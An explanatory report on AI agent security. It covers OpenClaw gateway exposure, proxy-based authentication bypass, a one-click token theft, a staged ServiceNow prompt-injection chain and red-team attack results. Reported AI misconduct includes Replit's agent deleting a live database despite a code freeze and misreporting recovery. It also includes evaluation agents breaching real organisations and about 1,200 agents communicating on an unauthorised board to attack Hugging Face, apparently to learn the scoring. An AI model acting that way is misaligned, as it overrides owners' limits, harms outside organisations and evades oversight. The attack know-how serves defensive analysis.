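An exposed agent is worse than an exposed database because an intruder can do more with it, but it won't always harm more people. A company's database may hold records on millions of people, while a personal agent usually has access to one person's accounts.

### What OpenClaw's gateway held

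OpenClaw spread rapidly in January 2026. In the last week of that month, it changed its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and then to OpenClaw. The owner controls it through the gateway, which handles messages, runs tools and serves a web page called the Control UI, all on one network port.

Moltbot's *Security*, the project's documentation from the end of that month, lists what the gateway's machine may store, including WhatsApp login data, tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack, keys for model providers, and transcripts containing private messages and file contents. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* quotes Cisco researchers on reports that OpenClaw had leaked keys in plain text.

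MITRE dates the discovery of hundreds of open ClawdBot control interfaces to 25 January. PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution* names the researcher as Jamieson O'Reilly and classifies the case as an exercise, so the discovery was research and not a criminal attack. Closing the port shuts an intruder out of the agent's chat, but any keys the intruder has copied keep working on other services until the owner replaces them.

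The *Network exposure* part of OpenClaw's current documentation describes the gateway's shared token or password for web requests as "effectively all-or-nothing operator access". A caller who asks for narrower rights still gets full operator access, so an owner can't use this credential to let a colleague only check the agent's status.

An intruder with administrator access may be able to run commands on the host machine without using the model. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway*, the current version turns on a terminal for administrators by default. This terminal opens a command line on the host unless the owner has put all of the agent's sessions in a sandbox.

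### How a reverse proxy made strangers look local

Many owners want to reach their agent from a phone or another building. One way is to use a reverse proxy, a program that accepts connections from outside and passes them to a service behind it. In January this common arrangement could undo OpenClaw's login check:

1. A stranger connected to the proxy's public address.
2. The proxy ran on the same machine as the gateway, so it opened its own connection to the gateway from 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself.
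3. The gateway saw a connection from its own machine and classed the visitor as local.
4. Local visitors received automatic trust. The gateway could let them in without authentication and approve their device without asking the owner.

orlyjamie and Steinberger, in *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, describe this flaw and correct it. Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, and orlyjamie is presumably O'Reilly's account on GitHub. An owner could have followed the advice to let the gateway accept only local connections and still have been exposed, because the proxy's connections were local.

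A proxy normally adds the visitor's real address to each request in a line called a header. A visitor can write that header too, so the gateway can't accept it without a check. After the fix, the owner lists the proxies the gateway should trust. If a request carries such a header but comes from a proxy that isn't on the list, the gateway no longer treats it as local. If the owner has also turned authentication off, the gateway refuses the connection. The owner still has to make the proxy overwrite any address the visitor supplied, because the gateway could otherwise accept a forged one.

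The same assumption was built into OpenClaw's connection to BlueBubbles, an app that relays Apple's iMessage. According to an advisory reproduced by GitLab, OpenClaw accepted incoming BlueBubbles messages from its own machine without checking the password. A stranger who came through a proxy could therefore insert messages that would reach the agent as if a contact had sent them.

OpenClaw has since reduced its trust in local connections. One login mode used to accept programs on the same machine without a token but now requires one, according to notes for a test release at the end of March. The gateway still automatically approves a new device that connects directly from the same machine.

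### A one-click takeover through the browser

An attacker could also reach a gateway that had no proxy and no public port, and the victim only had to click a link. MITRE dates this attack to 1 February. The public catalogue of software flaws lists the weakness as CVE-2026-25253, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10.

According to the catalogue text reproduced by the security vendor Aviatrix, OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 took a gateway's address from the link that opened the program. OpenClaw then connected to that address without asking the user and sent a token. The attack could therefore begin with a link that named the attacker's server, which would receive the token.

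MITRE describes the rest as cross-site request forgery, which AgentForger later adapted. The attacker's page used the victim's browser to reach the local gateway and take over the agent within milliseconds.

Limiting a service to the local machine keeps out other computers, but the user's browser runs on that machine and executes code from every site the user visits. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* describes such a weakness in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers. Before version 0.14.1, the program had no authentication between the page a developer used and the part that started servers, so a script on an unrelated website could connect to that part and run commands on the developer's machine. Docker has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for isolating MCP servers, but anyone can check the claim by testing the affected versions.

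### Did OpenClaw listen on all networks by default?

A computer has several network interfaces, such as Wi-Fi, wired, and an internal one that programs on the same computer use to connect to each other. Other machines can't connect to a program that listens only on the internal interface. If the program listens on all the computer's interfaces, any machine that can route traffic to the computer may be able to connect.

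Techzine and SiliconANGLE (2026) relay SecurityScorecard's claim that OpenClaw listened on all network interfaces by default. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines, instead reports that OpenClaw listened only locally by default.

The project's documentation supports Censys's account for ordinary installations. At the end of January, the gateway listened only locally by default, the setup wizard created a token, and the gateway refused connections if the owner had set neither a token nor a password. OpenClaw's *Gateway CLI* (2026), dated 12 January, adds that the gateway would not listen beyond the local machine without authentication.

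SecurityScorecard's claim fits installations in Docker, a common system for running programs in containers. A container has its own internal network, so the owner's browser can't reach a gateway that listens only inside it, even from the same computer. OpenClaw's Docker guide gives "lan", meaning all interfaces, as the default for containers, and *Networking and storage* explains that the setup script sets this so that the browser can connect. SecurityScorecard may have generalised from Docker installations, though its claim as reported isn't limited to them.

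Documentation shows what the developers intended, but the program may have behaved differently in unusual cases. *Network Security*, an unofficial guide, describes listening on all interfaces as an "extreme fallback" for the local setting. The current official pages also conflict on the default for containers. One gives all interfaces when OpenClaw detects a container, while the other gives local only and includes instructions for Docker users to change it.

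An agent that listens on all interfaces inside a container is exposed to the public internet only if someone also publishes the port, which makes it available outside the container. Even then, a firewall may block it. But OpenClaw warns that Docker sends traffic for published ports through its own forwarding rules, so the host's ordinary firewall rules may not apply, and the port may be open even if the owner thinks the firewall has closed it.

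The default therefore explains at most some of the exposure. Other owners changed the setting themselves or put a proxy in front of a local gateway, and these cases are hard to distinguish with an internet scan.

### What the counts of exposed agents measured

Censys searched for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", and the number it found grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. The count covers control pages that loaded, most of which still required a token before a visitor could do anything.

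Other companies found more. Cruz, in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted instances for the security ratings company Bitsight over nearly two weeks, so the total may include some that had already gone offline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports SecurityScorecard's early count. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) gives a much higher count and notes that lower figures had appeared the same day.

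| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January 2026 | Control pages, found by title | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Instances seen during the period | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Instances | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard | Early February | Internet addresses hosting them | 28,663 |
| SecurityScorecard | By 12 February | Instances | More than 135,000 |

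SecurityScorecard's two early figures come from the same scan but count different units. Its later total is more than three times the earlier one. New installations can't easily explain such a fast rise, so much of it probably came from scanning more of the internet, though SecurityScorecard said the real number was also growing as more people adopted OpenClaw.

SecurityScorecard's figures for vulnerable agents need even more care. The early reports put the share at 63%, but the company's page later gave 35.4%. The early reports also counted 12,812 instances where an attacker could run code. That is 32% of the instances or 45% of the addresses, so the 63% must have included other weaknesses or been calculated from a different total.

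Techzine reports that version 2026.1.29 fixed the three flaws SecurityScorecard had highlighted, and that most of the instances were running older versions. According to the published descriptions, an attacker can't use any of the three just by connecting to an open port. An outdated agent behind a token is therefore at risk, but not open to everyone who can reach it. CVE-2026-25253 requires the owner to click a link, another flaw requires a malicious project path in the Mac app, and the third lets an attacker who is already inside a Docker sandbox get out.

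Comparing counts from different sources can make a rise look like a fall. The web publication longform.social reports that Censys found 63,070 live instances on 31 March, and presents this as a fall of about 53% from SecurityScorecard's 135,000. If the March figure is right, it is almost three times what Censys found in January.

Tens of thousands of OpenClaw control pages were reachable in early 2026, but these counts don't measure how many agents would have obeyed a stranger. A token protects an agent only if nobody else can guess it. The current gateway won't start with a blank token or one copied from the documentation's examples, and its security audit warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters.

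### The four failures that NVIDIA's red team kept finding

With permission, a red team attacks systems to find their weaknesses. NVIDIA's red team repeatedly found the same four failures in agents: no access control, tools that run arbitrary code, no limits on outbound connections, and secrets that the agent can read. An OpenClaw installation from January could have all four.

- **Access control:** OpenClaw required a login by default, but a badly configured proxy could bypass it. The current version still lets owners choose a mode with no authentication, which the project recommends only for trusted use on one machine.
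- **Code execution:** The sandbox was optional. With it off, commands ran directly on the gateway's machine, without an approval prompt unless the owner had set one up.
- **Outbound connections:** MITRE found that a single agent could have full access to files, credentials and the network, with no boundary between them.
- **Readable secrets:** The keys were in files on the machine where the agent ran commands. The project advised owners to keep secrets out of any folder the agent could reach.

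Fixing one of these failures protects against only some attacks. Limits on where an agent can send data can stop a misled agent from sending a key to an attacker's server, but they don't stop an intruder in the control page from asking for the key and reading it in the reply. Requiring a login keeps that intruder out, but it doesn't protect the agent from a hostile web page that it opens for its owner.

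Stolen credentials are valuable even if the agent's owner has nothing interesting in their files. The security company Hunt.io notes in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) that exposed control interfaces store credentials for several AI services. A thief can use these at the owner's expense. SecurityScorecard also expected criminals to use the machines themselves to mine cryptocurrency or attack other targets.

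### Misconfiguration without an attacker

A misconfiguration gives an agent or an outsider more access than the task needs. Some misconfigurations do harm even without an intruder, because an ordinary request may be enough to put that extra access to use.

On OpenClaw's first day, a friendly tester asked the agent to list everything in its owner's home folder, and it posted the whole list in a group chat. Nobody had stolen anything, but the file and folder names revealed the owner's projects and the software he used. According to Moltbot's documentation, this is typical, and in most failures "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

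Sharing an agent can also expose private conversations. By default, Moltbot put all direct messages into one session so that its owner could continue a conversation across apps and devices. If the owner lets a colleague message the agent, both people's messages enter the same context, and the agent may use something the owner told it in private when it answers the colleague. The default becomes a misconfiguration once a second person uses the agent, even though nobody has changed the setting. The documentation recommends a separate session for each person when an agent is shared.

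#### The Replit database

Replit's coding agent did more damage in July 2025, when it deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, a software investor who publicly described the incident, was using the agent to build an application. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran commands that deleted the database. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

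Lemkin's freeze was only text in the agent's context. The agent still had credentials that allowed it to delete live data, and the harness didn't check its commands against the freeze. Like a line in `CLAUDE.md` that forbids the agent to touch a directory, the freeze worked only if the model followed it.

The agent also didn't need that access. A coding agent can usually build and test an application on a copy of the data, where a mistaken deletion does little harm. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the same mistaken command would destroy only test data, however the model interpreted the freeze.

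#### Test environments that reached real organisations

In a cybersecurity evaluation, a developer tests how capable a model is by asking it to break into a practice target. Because the model is supposed to attack, the test is safe only if the environment prevents it from reaching anything other than that target.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during its own misconfigured evaluations, which dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 placed a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

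In these tests, the environments let the models reach real systems, and the models broke into organisations' systems while doing the kind of work the evaluation called for. No outsider had planted instructions or stolen a password. Training the models to resist injection would not have helped, because the instruction to attack came from the people running the test.

OpenAI had a larger incident the same month, when agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face. In August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the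 evaluation's scoring program worked.

A wrong setting explains less of this case than of Anthropic's. The isolation failed, but the agents also found a way to communicate and worked together on a target outside the test. Someone who tests only the obvious outside connections in such an environment could miss a route that hundreds of agents find after many more attempts.

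## How much do default settings decide the risk?

An agent's developer chooses its default settings. Pirch and colleagues expect a typical user to keep them, since tightening them safely takes expert knowledge. The defaults therefore apply to many people who never thought about them. When planted text misleads the model, the defaults determine whether the agent can act at once or is held back by an approval prompt, a sandbox or a missing permission.

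### Open, partial, closed and tiered defaults

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared 21 agent products and frameworks as they stood in April 2026. They distinguish four default stances:

- **Open:** the agent may do anything, and the user has to take permissions away.
- **Partial:** common actions go through, while dangerous ones need approval.
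- **Closed:** the agent may do nothing until the user allows it.
- **Tiered:** different layers of the system start with different rules. Tools inside a sandbox may run freely, for example, while the agent itself starts with no permissions.

The table starts from their comparison. The entries for Claude Code and Amp follow the makers' more recent documentation. The comparison doesn't cover Amp, so the table uses the comparison's definitions to classify Amp's stance. The entries on project servers come from Adversa's tests, and the entry on Codex's MCP tools comes from Bolin's account of Codex. OpenClaw's row describes what Pirch and colleagues and MITRE found. A dash means none of these sources gives a default.

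| Product and stance | File writes | Shell commands | Network | New tools | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider, open | No sandbox | No sandbox | No sandbox | – | None recorded |
| Amp, open | Without asking | Without asking | – | – | Only if the owner adds a plugin |
| Cursor, partial | Automatic | Asks first | – | Project's servers start once the user trusts the folder | For shell commands |
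| Claude Code, partial | A classifier reviews most actions | A classifier reviews most actions | List of allowed hosts, if the sandbox is on | Project can approve its own servers once the user trusts the folder | Few prompts in Auto mode |
| Codex, closed | Free inside the workspace | Free inside the sandbox | Off | MCP tools run outside the sandbox | To cross the sandbox boundary |
| Gemini CLI, closed | Asks first | Asks first | – | Project's servers start once the user trusts the folder | For every action |
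| Copilot CLI, closed | Only in trusted folders | Asks first | – | Project's servers start once the user trusts the folder | Per command, or once for a session |
| OpenClaw, tiered | On the host machine | On the host machine | Open | Skills get the agent's full privileges | Only if the owner sets it up |

The labels "open", "partial" and "closed" are less precise than the rows. Codex counts as closed although it can edit files and run commands in its workspace without asking. In April, Claude Code and Gemini CLI both asked before every action, yet Wang and colleagues called Claude Code partial and Gemini CLI closed. They also list Cursor and Copilot CLI as open when the user has turned on a mode that skips approvals, which is not a default setting. Someone choosing between products would learn more by checking how each one handles a particular action, such as a request to an unfamiliar web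 address.

OpenClaw's tiered default sounds safer than it is. It denies permissions to the agent layer and allows tools inside the sandbox, but OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default, so the tools run on the owner's machine.

The comparison's date also matters, because products change their defaults. Wang and colleagues argue that no product trusted a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe, and that 15 of the 21 asked people for approval while the agent was working. Claude Code now usually starts in Auto mode, where a classifier makes most of those safety judgements.

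### How "always allow" widens a strict default

A user who starts with a strict default may not keep it for long. Approval prompts often include a button such as "always allow", which stores the answer so that the user isn't asked about the same request again. Wang and colleagues found this to be the most common way products cut the number of prompts. Each click adds a permission, and most products never prompt the user to remove one. The researchers call this gradual buildup of permissions "scope creep".

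Suppose a developer uses an agent that by default asks before running any command. The agent needs to run the project's tests many times an hour, so on the first day the developer tells it to always allow the test command. This reasonable exception removes most of the protection the default offered, because tests are programs and the agent can edit them. The agent can now run any code that it first writes into a test, including code that reads a login key and sends it somewhere. If it comes across a planted instruction to do this a month later, the developer won't see the approval prompt that might have stopped it.

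How much access a user grants with one click depends on how long the permission lasts. Copilot CLI can keep a permission for one session, so the next session starts without it. Claude Code can store one permanently. Manus, which runs on a rented cloud machine, also stores "always allow" answers, so its permissions can grow, although the machine's own boundary stays fixed after it starts. Users of other products can often remove a permission by editing the settings, but Wang and colleagues found no product that showed users how far their permissions had grown during a session.

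They document how drift can happen but don't measure how often it does, since they worked from public documentation and ran no user studies. They cite the deletion of Replit's live database, but trace it to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during development. That access was too broad from the start, so the incident is a poor example of drift. Elsewhere they use the same incident as evidence against open defaults, which they call the source of every public incident they collected. To support that claim, they would need more than one named case. They would also need the number of people using each default, because a popular product will have more incidents than an obscure one with the same settings.

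Developers can make a default more permissive for every user without any action from them. Amp stopped asking for approval in its standard setup. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default*, updated in June 2026, certain agents now switch on automatically when a new customer installs the product. When existing customers upgrade, the agents they had already enabled and customised stay unchanged.

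### The three defaults behind the ServiceNow theft

ServiceNow is also the clearest case of how individually sensible defaults can combine into an attack. The ticket theft that AppOmni staged there depended on one agent's ability to call on another. ServiceNow calls this agent discovery, and AppOmni traces it to three defaults in Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features:

1. The model supports agent discovery. Customers could choose between two models when AppOmni ran its test, and both supported it.
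2. Agents that an administrator publishes to the same assistant automatically join one team. An agent can call only on members of its own team.
3. Publishing an agent also marks it as discoverable, so that others on the team can find it.

AppOmni says the default model is ServiceNow's own, while ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists Azure OpenAI as the default provider. This difference doesn't affect the attack, because both allow discovery.

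With these defaults, two background components handle the recruiting. One manages the task and passes work between agents. The other, the Orchestrator, searches the team for the discoverable agent best suited to the job. AppOmni notes that most users and even many administrators don't know these components exist.

For the test, Aaron Costello published several agents to a channel that only an administrator could open. Two were ready-made ServiceNow agents. The first could read and summarise incident tickets, and the second could read, create and update records across a large family of tables. Using a low-privileged account, Costello planted text in a ticket suggesting that the agent find another agent if necessary. The first agent then got the second to copy the protected ticket's contents into the attacker's ticket.

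The attack needed every step to succeed, so an administrator could have stopped it in several places.

| Step | What allowed it | A single change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent reads the attacker's text | Its task includes a field that the ticket's author fills in | Keep that field out of the agent's input, at some cost to its usefulness |
| The model adopts the planted request | ServiceNow's injection protection was on but didn't stop it | No setting does this reliably |
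| The first agent recruits the second | The three discovery defaults | Put the agents in separate teams, or make the second one undiscoverable |
| The second agent reads the protected ticket | It runs with the privileges of the person who started the task | Run it under an identity that can't read that ticket |
| The second agent writes to the attacker's ticket | Its tool runs without confirmation | Put the tool in supervised mode |

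Separating the teams looks like the best of these changes, because it works even if the administrator isn't paying attention. It doesn't protect against an agent that can do the damage alone, and AppOmni accepts that a misled agent could still misuse its own team's capabilities. Supervised mode covers more cases, but it relies on the administrator noticing that an update to a stranger's ticket is odd, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them. A separate property, which ServiceNow leaves off by default, can cancel supervision by making all the tools in a workflow run autonomously.

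In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. Where the system could send outgoing mail, he could also have the contents of records emailed out.

Only some of ServiceNow's defaults are restrictive. Long-term memory is off, and ServiceNow's *Microsoft Teams channel management AI agent* describes a ready-made agent that other companies' agents can't use unless an administrator allows it. Administrators can also choose which assistants may discover an agent and which roles may use it, according to ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer*. But the additional check on MCP tool calls is off by default, and a "kill switch" for runaway automation only issues a warning by default. The switch triggers only when at least 25 records have each set off the automation repeatedly, so the theft of a single ticket would not trigger it in any mode.

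CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* confirms ServiceNow's answer that the agents behaved as intended. It adds that ServiceNow patched a separate flaw that AppOmni found in October 2025, which let an outsider impersonate a legitimate user. ServiceNow thus fixed that flaw itself and left customers to manage the discovery defaults, though whether an unsafe default counts as a flaw is debatable.

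AppOmni's article advertises AgentGuard, a monitoring product that Costello built in response to this research, so AppOmni has a reason to stress how hard the problem is to manage by hand. But most of the protections the article describes are settings customers already have, and ServiceNow's documentation confirms some of the defaults. MIT's AI Agent Index lists the finding as research into a risk, not as an incident.

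### Four agents at their recommended settings

AppOmni tested one product in one configuration, so the fixes in the table follow from how the attack works and not from a comparison. Pirch and colleagues ran the same attacks against four personal agents with different protections:

- OpenClaw, in its standard form.
- IronClaw, a rewrite of the same idea that puts security first and runs many of its tools in sandboxes.
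- Nanobot, whose developers keep the program small so that people can check it.
- NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper, which runs OpenClaw inside a locked-down container and filters its network traffic.

The researchers used each project's recommended settings and gave all four agents the same open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. The attacker was either someone the agent had accepted as a chat partner or the publisher of a skill that the agent installed. Each test began from an identical copy of the machine. A monitor in the operating system recorded what the agent did, so the researchers didn't have to trust the agent's own account of its actions. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in up to three attempts.

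The table gives successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent. Some didn't apply because the agent lacked the feature under attack.

| Type of attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run injected commands or downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Reach or alter data of other users or skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reach the agent's code, settings or secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
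| Send messages or fetch web addresses freely | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Tamper with logs or evade the security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The third row, which covers the attacks that a sandbox should stop, has the largest differences. OpenClaw ran without a sandbox and failed to stop any of the five attacks. Nanobot stopped all five, but the researchers had turned on its sandbox because the project's documentation recommends it. Nanobot's developers leave it off by default because it works only on Linux. A user who doesn't turn it on would probably do much worse.

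Pirch and colleagues didn't rerun the attacks with stricter settings than the recommended ones. The closest substitute is to compare OpenClaw with NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside stronger boundaries. Those boundaries stopped five of the 16 attacks. Attackers could no longer rewrite the agent's program, change its configuration, read secrets from its environment, collect stored credentials or make it open any web address they chose. The comparison is imperfect because the two agents used different chat services and may have contained different versions of OpenClaw, but it suggests that an owner who adds a good sandbox and a network filter to OpenClaw would stop about a third of these attacks, including some of the most damaging.

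The other eleven attacks worked inside the container. The container isolates the whole agent but doesn't separate the people who share it, so one user could still obtain another's secret. The separate sessions that OpenClaw recommends for shared agents might not have been enough, because attackers could also access the stored records of other people's sessions.

All four agents let one user take another's data, and all four would message an outsider at an attacker's request. The researchers found no protection against either attack in any of them, so better defaults couldn't have helped. Some existing safeguards were too weak to rely on. For example, OpenClaw's security audit looked for a particular dangerous function call but recognised only one way of writing it.

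Changing the model could make more difference to OpenClaw than adding NVIDIA's wrapper. Replacing Qwen with GPT-5.5 cut the number of successful attacks from 16 to 5. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell to 11, the same as with the wrapper. IronClaw's total fell only from 7 to 6 with GPT-5.5. This doesn't mean OpenClaw is safer than IronClaw, because the researchers reworded some attacks on IronClaw when a model refused but, to save money, didn't rework the failed attacks on OpenClaw. A real attacker would have kept trying, and the earlier evidence on adaptive attacks suggests that some of those attempts would have succeeded. Rewording is less likely to help with the five attacks that the wrapper stopped, because the container blocks the action even if the model attempts it.

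### The system prompt as a default

The defaults that a developer chooses for the user include the model and the system prompt, the standing text that tells the model what kind of assistant it is. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) measured how much this text changes an email agent's response to phishing. The study used ordinary phishing emails, which were written to fool people and contained no instructions meant for the model.

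The agent had to read an email and either go ahead with the link in it or block it. Litvak gave 11 models ten different system prompts and tested every combination on 2,000 emails, for a total of 220,000 decisions. A language model wrote the text of the emails. Half were phishing emails with real malicious links from public lists. Six of the prompts ranged from cautious to permissive, and the table gives their results averaged over the 11 models.

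| Emphasis of the system prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance | 30% | 30% |
| Trust in context | 37% | 32% |
| Helpfulness | 40% | 36% |
| Task only, no persona | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The prompt that asked for efficiency contained nothing malicious, and a company might well write something similar for a productivity assistant. With that prompt, models let through more than half of the phishing on average. With the security-first prompt, they let through very little phishing but blocked more than half of the legitimate email, so hardly anyone would keep using it. GPT-4o-mini let through anywhere from under 1% to 97% of the phishing, depending on the prompt.

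In Litvak's study, the share of phishing let through varied more between models than between prompts. Averaged over the same six prompts, it ranged from 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 67% for GPT-4o-mini, a difference of 64 percentage points. The difference between the most cautious and the most permissive prompt was 48 points. These averages don't support Litvak's conclusion that configuration had a larger effect than any other factor in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also blocked 70% of the legitimate email, so neither comparison is enough to identify a good choice. It is safer to conclude that the prompt and the model have to be tested together.

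A smaller experiment on two Gemini models supports this. Litvak separately varied the system prompt, which serves as the default, and the wording of each request. A security-minded system prompt raised the share of phishing that Gemini 3 Flash caught by 32 points on average, while a security-minded request raised it by only 0.9. The request's average effect was small because it improved detection from 52.8% to 67.4% under a neutral system prompt but reduced it from 98.5% to 85.7% under a security-minded one.

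Litvak then looked for a prompt that would catch phishing without blocking so much legitimate email. The most successful prompt told the model to compare the sender's domain with the domain in the link. With this instruction, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate email. An attacker can defeat the check by registering a domain for about ten dollars a year and using it for both the sender's address and the link. The phishing emails included 73 of this kind, and GPT-4o-mini caught only 30.1% of them. With the prompt that only stated the task, the models caught 81.2% of them on average. The narrow instruction had led most of the models to stop considering other signs of fraud.

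The low rate of blocked email also depended on the choice of test emails. The two domains matched in 98.4% of the legitimate ones, but real colleagues often send links to shared documents or video meetings on other companies' sites. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails with such links, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% of them.

A revised prompt told the models they could still block an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini then caught 76.7% of the harder phishing emails and blocked 8.2% of the legitimate ones. With the same prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more of the phishing but blocked 67.6% of the legitimate emails. A vendor may therefore change an agent's security by replacing its model, even if the prompt and settings stay the same.

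These figures show that a default written as text can greatly change an agent's behaviour without setting a limit on it. They come from a single-author preprint that used artificial emails and mostly small, fast models that developers have since replaced, so they can't predict what a current agent would do. They also don't measure resistance to planted instructions.

### What happened when Microsoft blocked macros

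Office macros are a useful test of whether a default setting can change what attackers do. For years, Office warned users about macros in downloaded documents but let them run these with one click, so attackers put instructions to click in their documents. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default and remove the one-click option. It paused the change in July after user complaints and resumed it later that month.

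Criminal groups that had relied on macros largely moved away from them, some before the default block had reached most users. The block made the attack unreliable for anyone who had to send it to thousands of strangers, because most recipients would never look for the setting that turned macros back on. This worked without making macros safe or teaching people to refuse them.

The attackers kept using email, but many began sending disk images and archives containing shortcut files, and later OneNote documents with embedded programs. Disk images were attractive because they could bypass the block. Windows marks files from the internet, and Office checks for that mark before it allows a macro to run. At first, a document inside a downloaded disk image didn't inherit the mark, so Office treated it as a local file. Microsoft closed that gap in November 2022.

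The macro block supports the case for strict defaults, but we can learn little from it about how much crime they prevent overall, because attackers changed their methods partly in anticipation and other defences were changing at the same time. It shows most clearly that a default can close one route for a very large number of people, and that attackers then look for the next easiest one.

A strict default can protect agents in the same way from settings files in a stranger's project, but not from text planted in an email, a web page or an instruction file. So the next defaults that matter are those that limit what an agent can do after reading planted text. Attackers may still have an easy way around these limits, as they did with disk images. For example, Codex turns off network access for commands in its sandbox, but a connected MCP tool may have its own network connection.

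## Is an unsafe default a vulnerability, and who should fix it?

Many software projects include commands that a code editor can run automatically, for example to start a build when a developer opens the folder. Microsoft's editor, VS Code, has a feature called Workspace Trust that blocks these commands until the developer confirms that they trust the project. Anysphere's editor, Cursor, is derived from VS Code and has the same feature, but Anysphere ships it with the feature off by default.

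Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) describes an attack in which someone publishes a repository containing a task set to run when the folder opens. If a developer opens the folder in Cursor with the default settings, the editor runs the task without a confirmation prompt, before the developer has asked the model for anything. The task runs with the developer's own access to files, cloud accounts and company services.

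Anysphere had known about the problem for some time. Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch* cites a GitHub issue from November 2023 in which a maintainer replied that Workspace Trust was off by default and that users could turn it on. Anysphere told Oasis that the feature disables Cursor's AI functions, according to Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025). The company promised clearer guidance but did not promise to change the default. As of September 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* documentation still listed the setting as off by default and recommended a basic text editor for untrusted repositories.

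Anysphere's reason for leaving the whole feature off doesn't explain why it leaves automatic tasks on. Oasis also suggested a separate setting that stops only those tasks, so a developer could block them without losing the AI functions. The rival editor Zed introduced a restricted mode in December 2025. Until the user trusts a project, Zed ignores the project's settings and doesn't start the MCP servers or other helper programs they configure. These restrictions don't in themselves require switching off the model.

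Cursor is stricter with its own agent than with the projects a user opens. By default, the user must approve terminal commands that the model requests and every MCP connection. A stranger's project can therefore run a command that Cursor's agent would have needed approval to run.

### What can a user know when the dialog appears?

Vendors have a reasonable case. Developers have long run other people's code, and a project's tests or build scripts can do harm in any editor. No vendor can vet every repository. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* calls the arrangement "shared responsibility", in which customers choose which repositories, tools and MCP servers to bring in, and Cursor provides controls. ServiceNow responded similarly, saying that its agents had behaved as intended.

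Anthropic told Adversa that it treats accepting a folder as consent, so it considers code execution a vulnerability only if the code runs before the user answers the dialog. This rule is clear and easy to test. It also makes Cursor's default harder to defend than Claude Code's, because Cursor's users get no dialog. Cursor has to treat opening a folder as consent, although people often open a folder to see what is in it.

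Pirch and colleagues argue that a system should be reasonably secure even if its user has no expert knowledge. They were writing about personal agents, but the argument applies equally to coding tools and is much older than both. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) cites a 1975 paper in which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that "the default situation is lack of access". Coding agents routinely reverse that rule by starting with access to the user's files, credentials and network connection.

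Optional protections also help only the people who find them. Companies can lock Claude Code's settings centrally so that no project can override them. In Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026), Adversa's Alex Polyakov said he rarely saw companies do this, though that is only one vendor's impression.

A coding agent that strictly followed the 1975 rule could do nothing until its user had granted a long list of permissions, and many users would grant them without reading them. Both positions therefore depend on whether the user can make an informed choice when the permission dialog appears.

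To choose well, the user needs to know which programs will start, what they can access and whether the answer also covers later changes. Adversa found that Claude Code's dialog named no programs. The word "here" in the dialog also wrongly suggested that the programs could access only the project folder.

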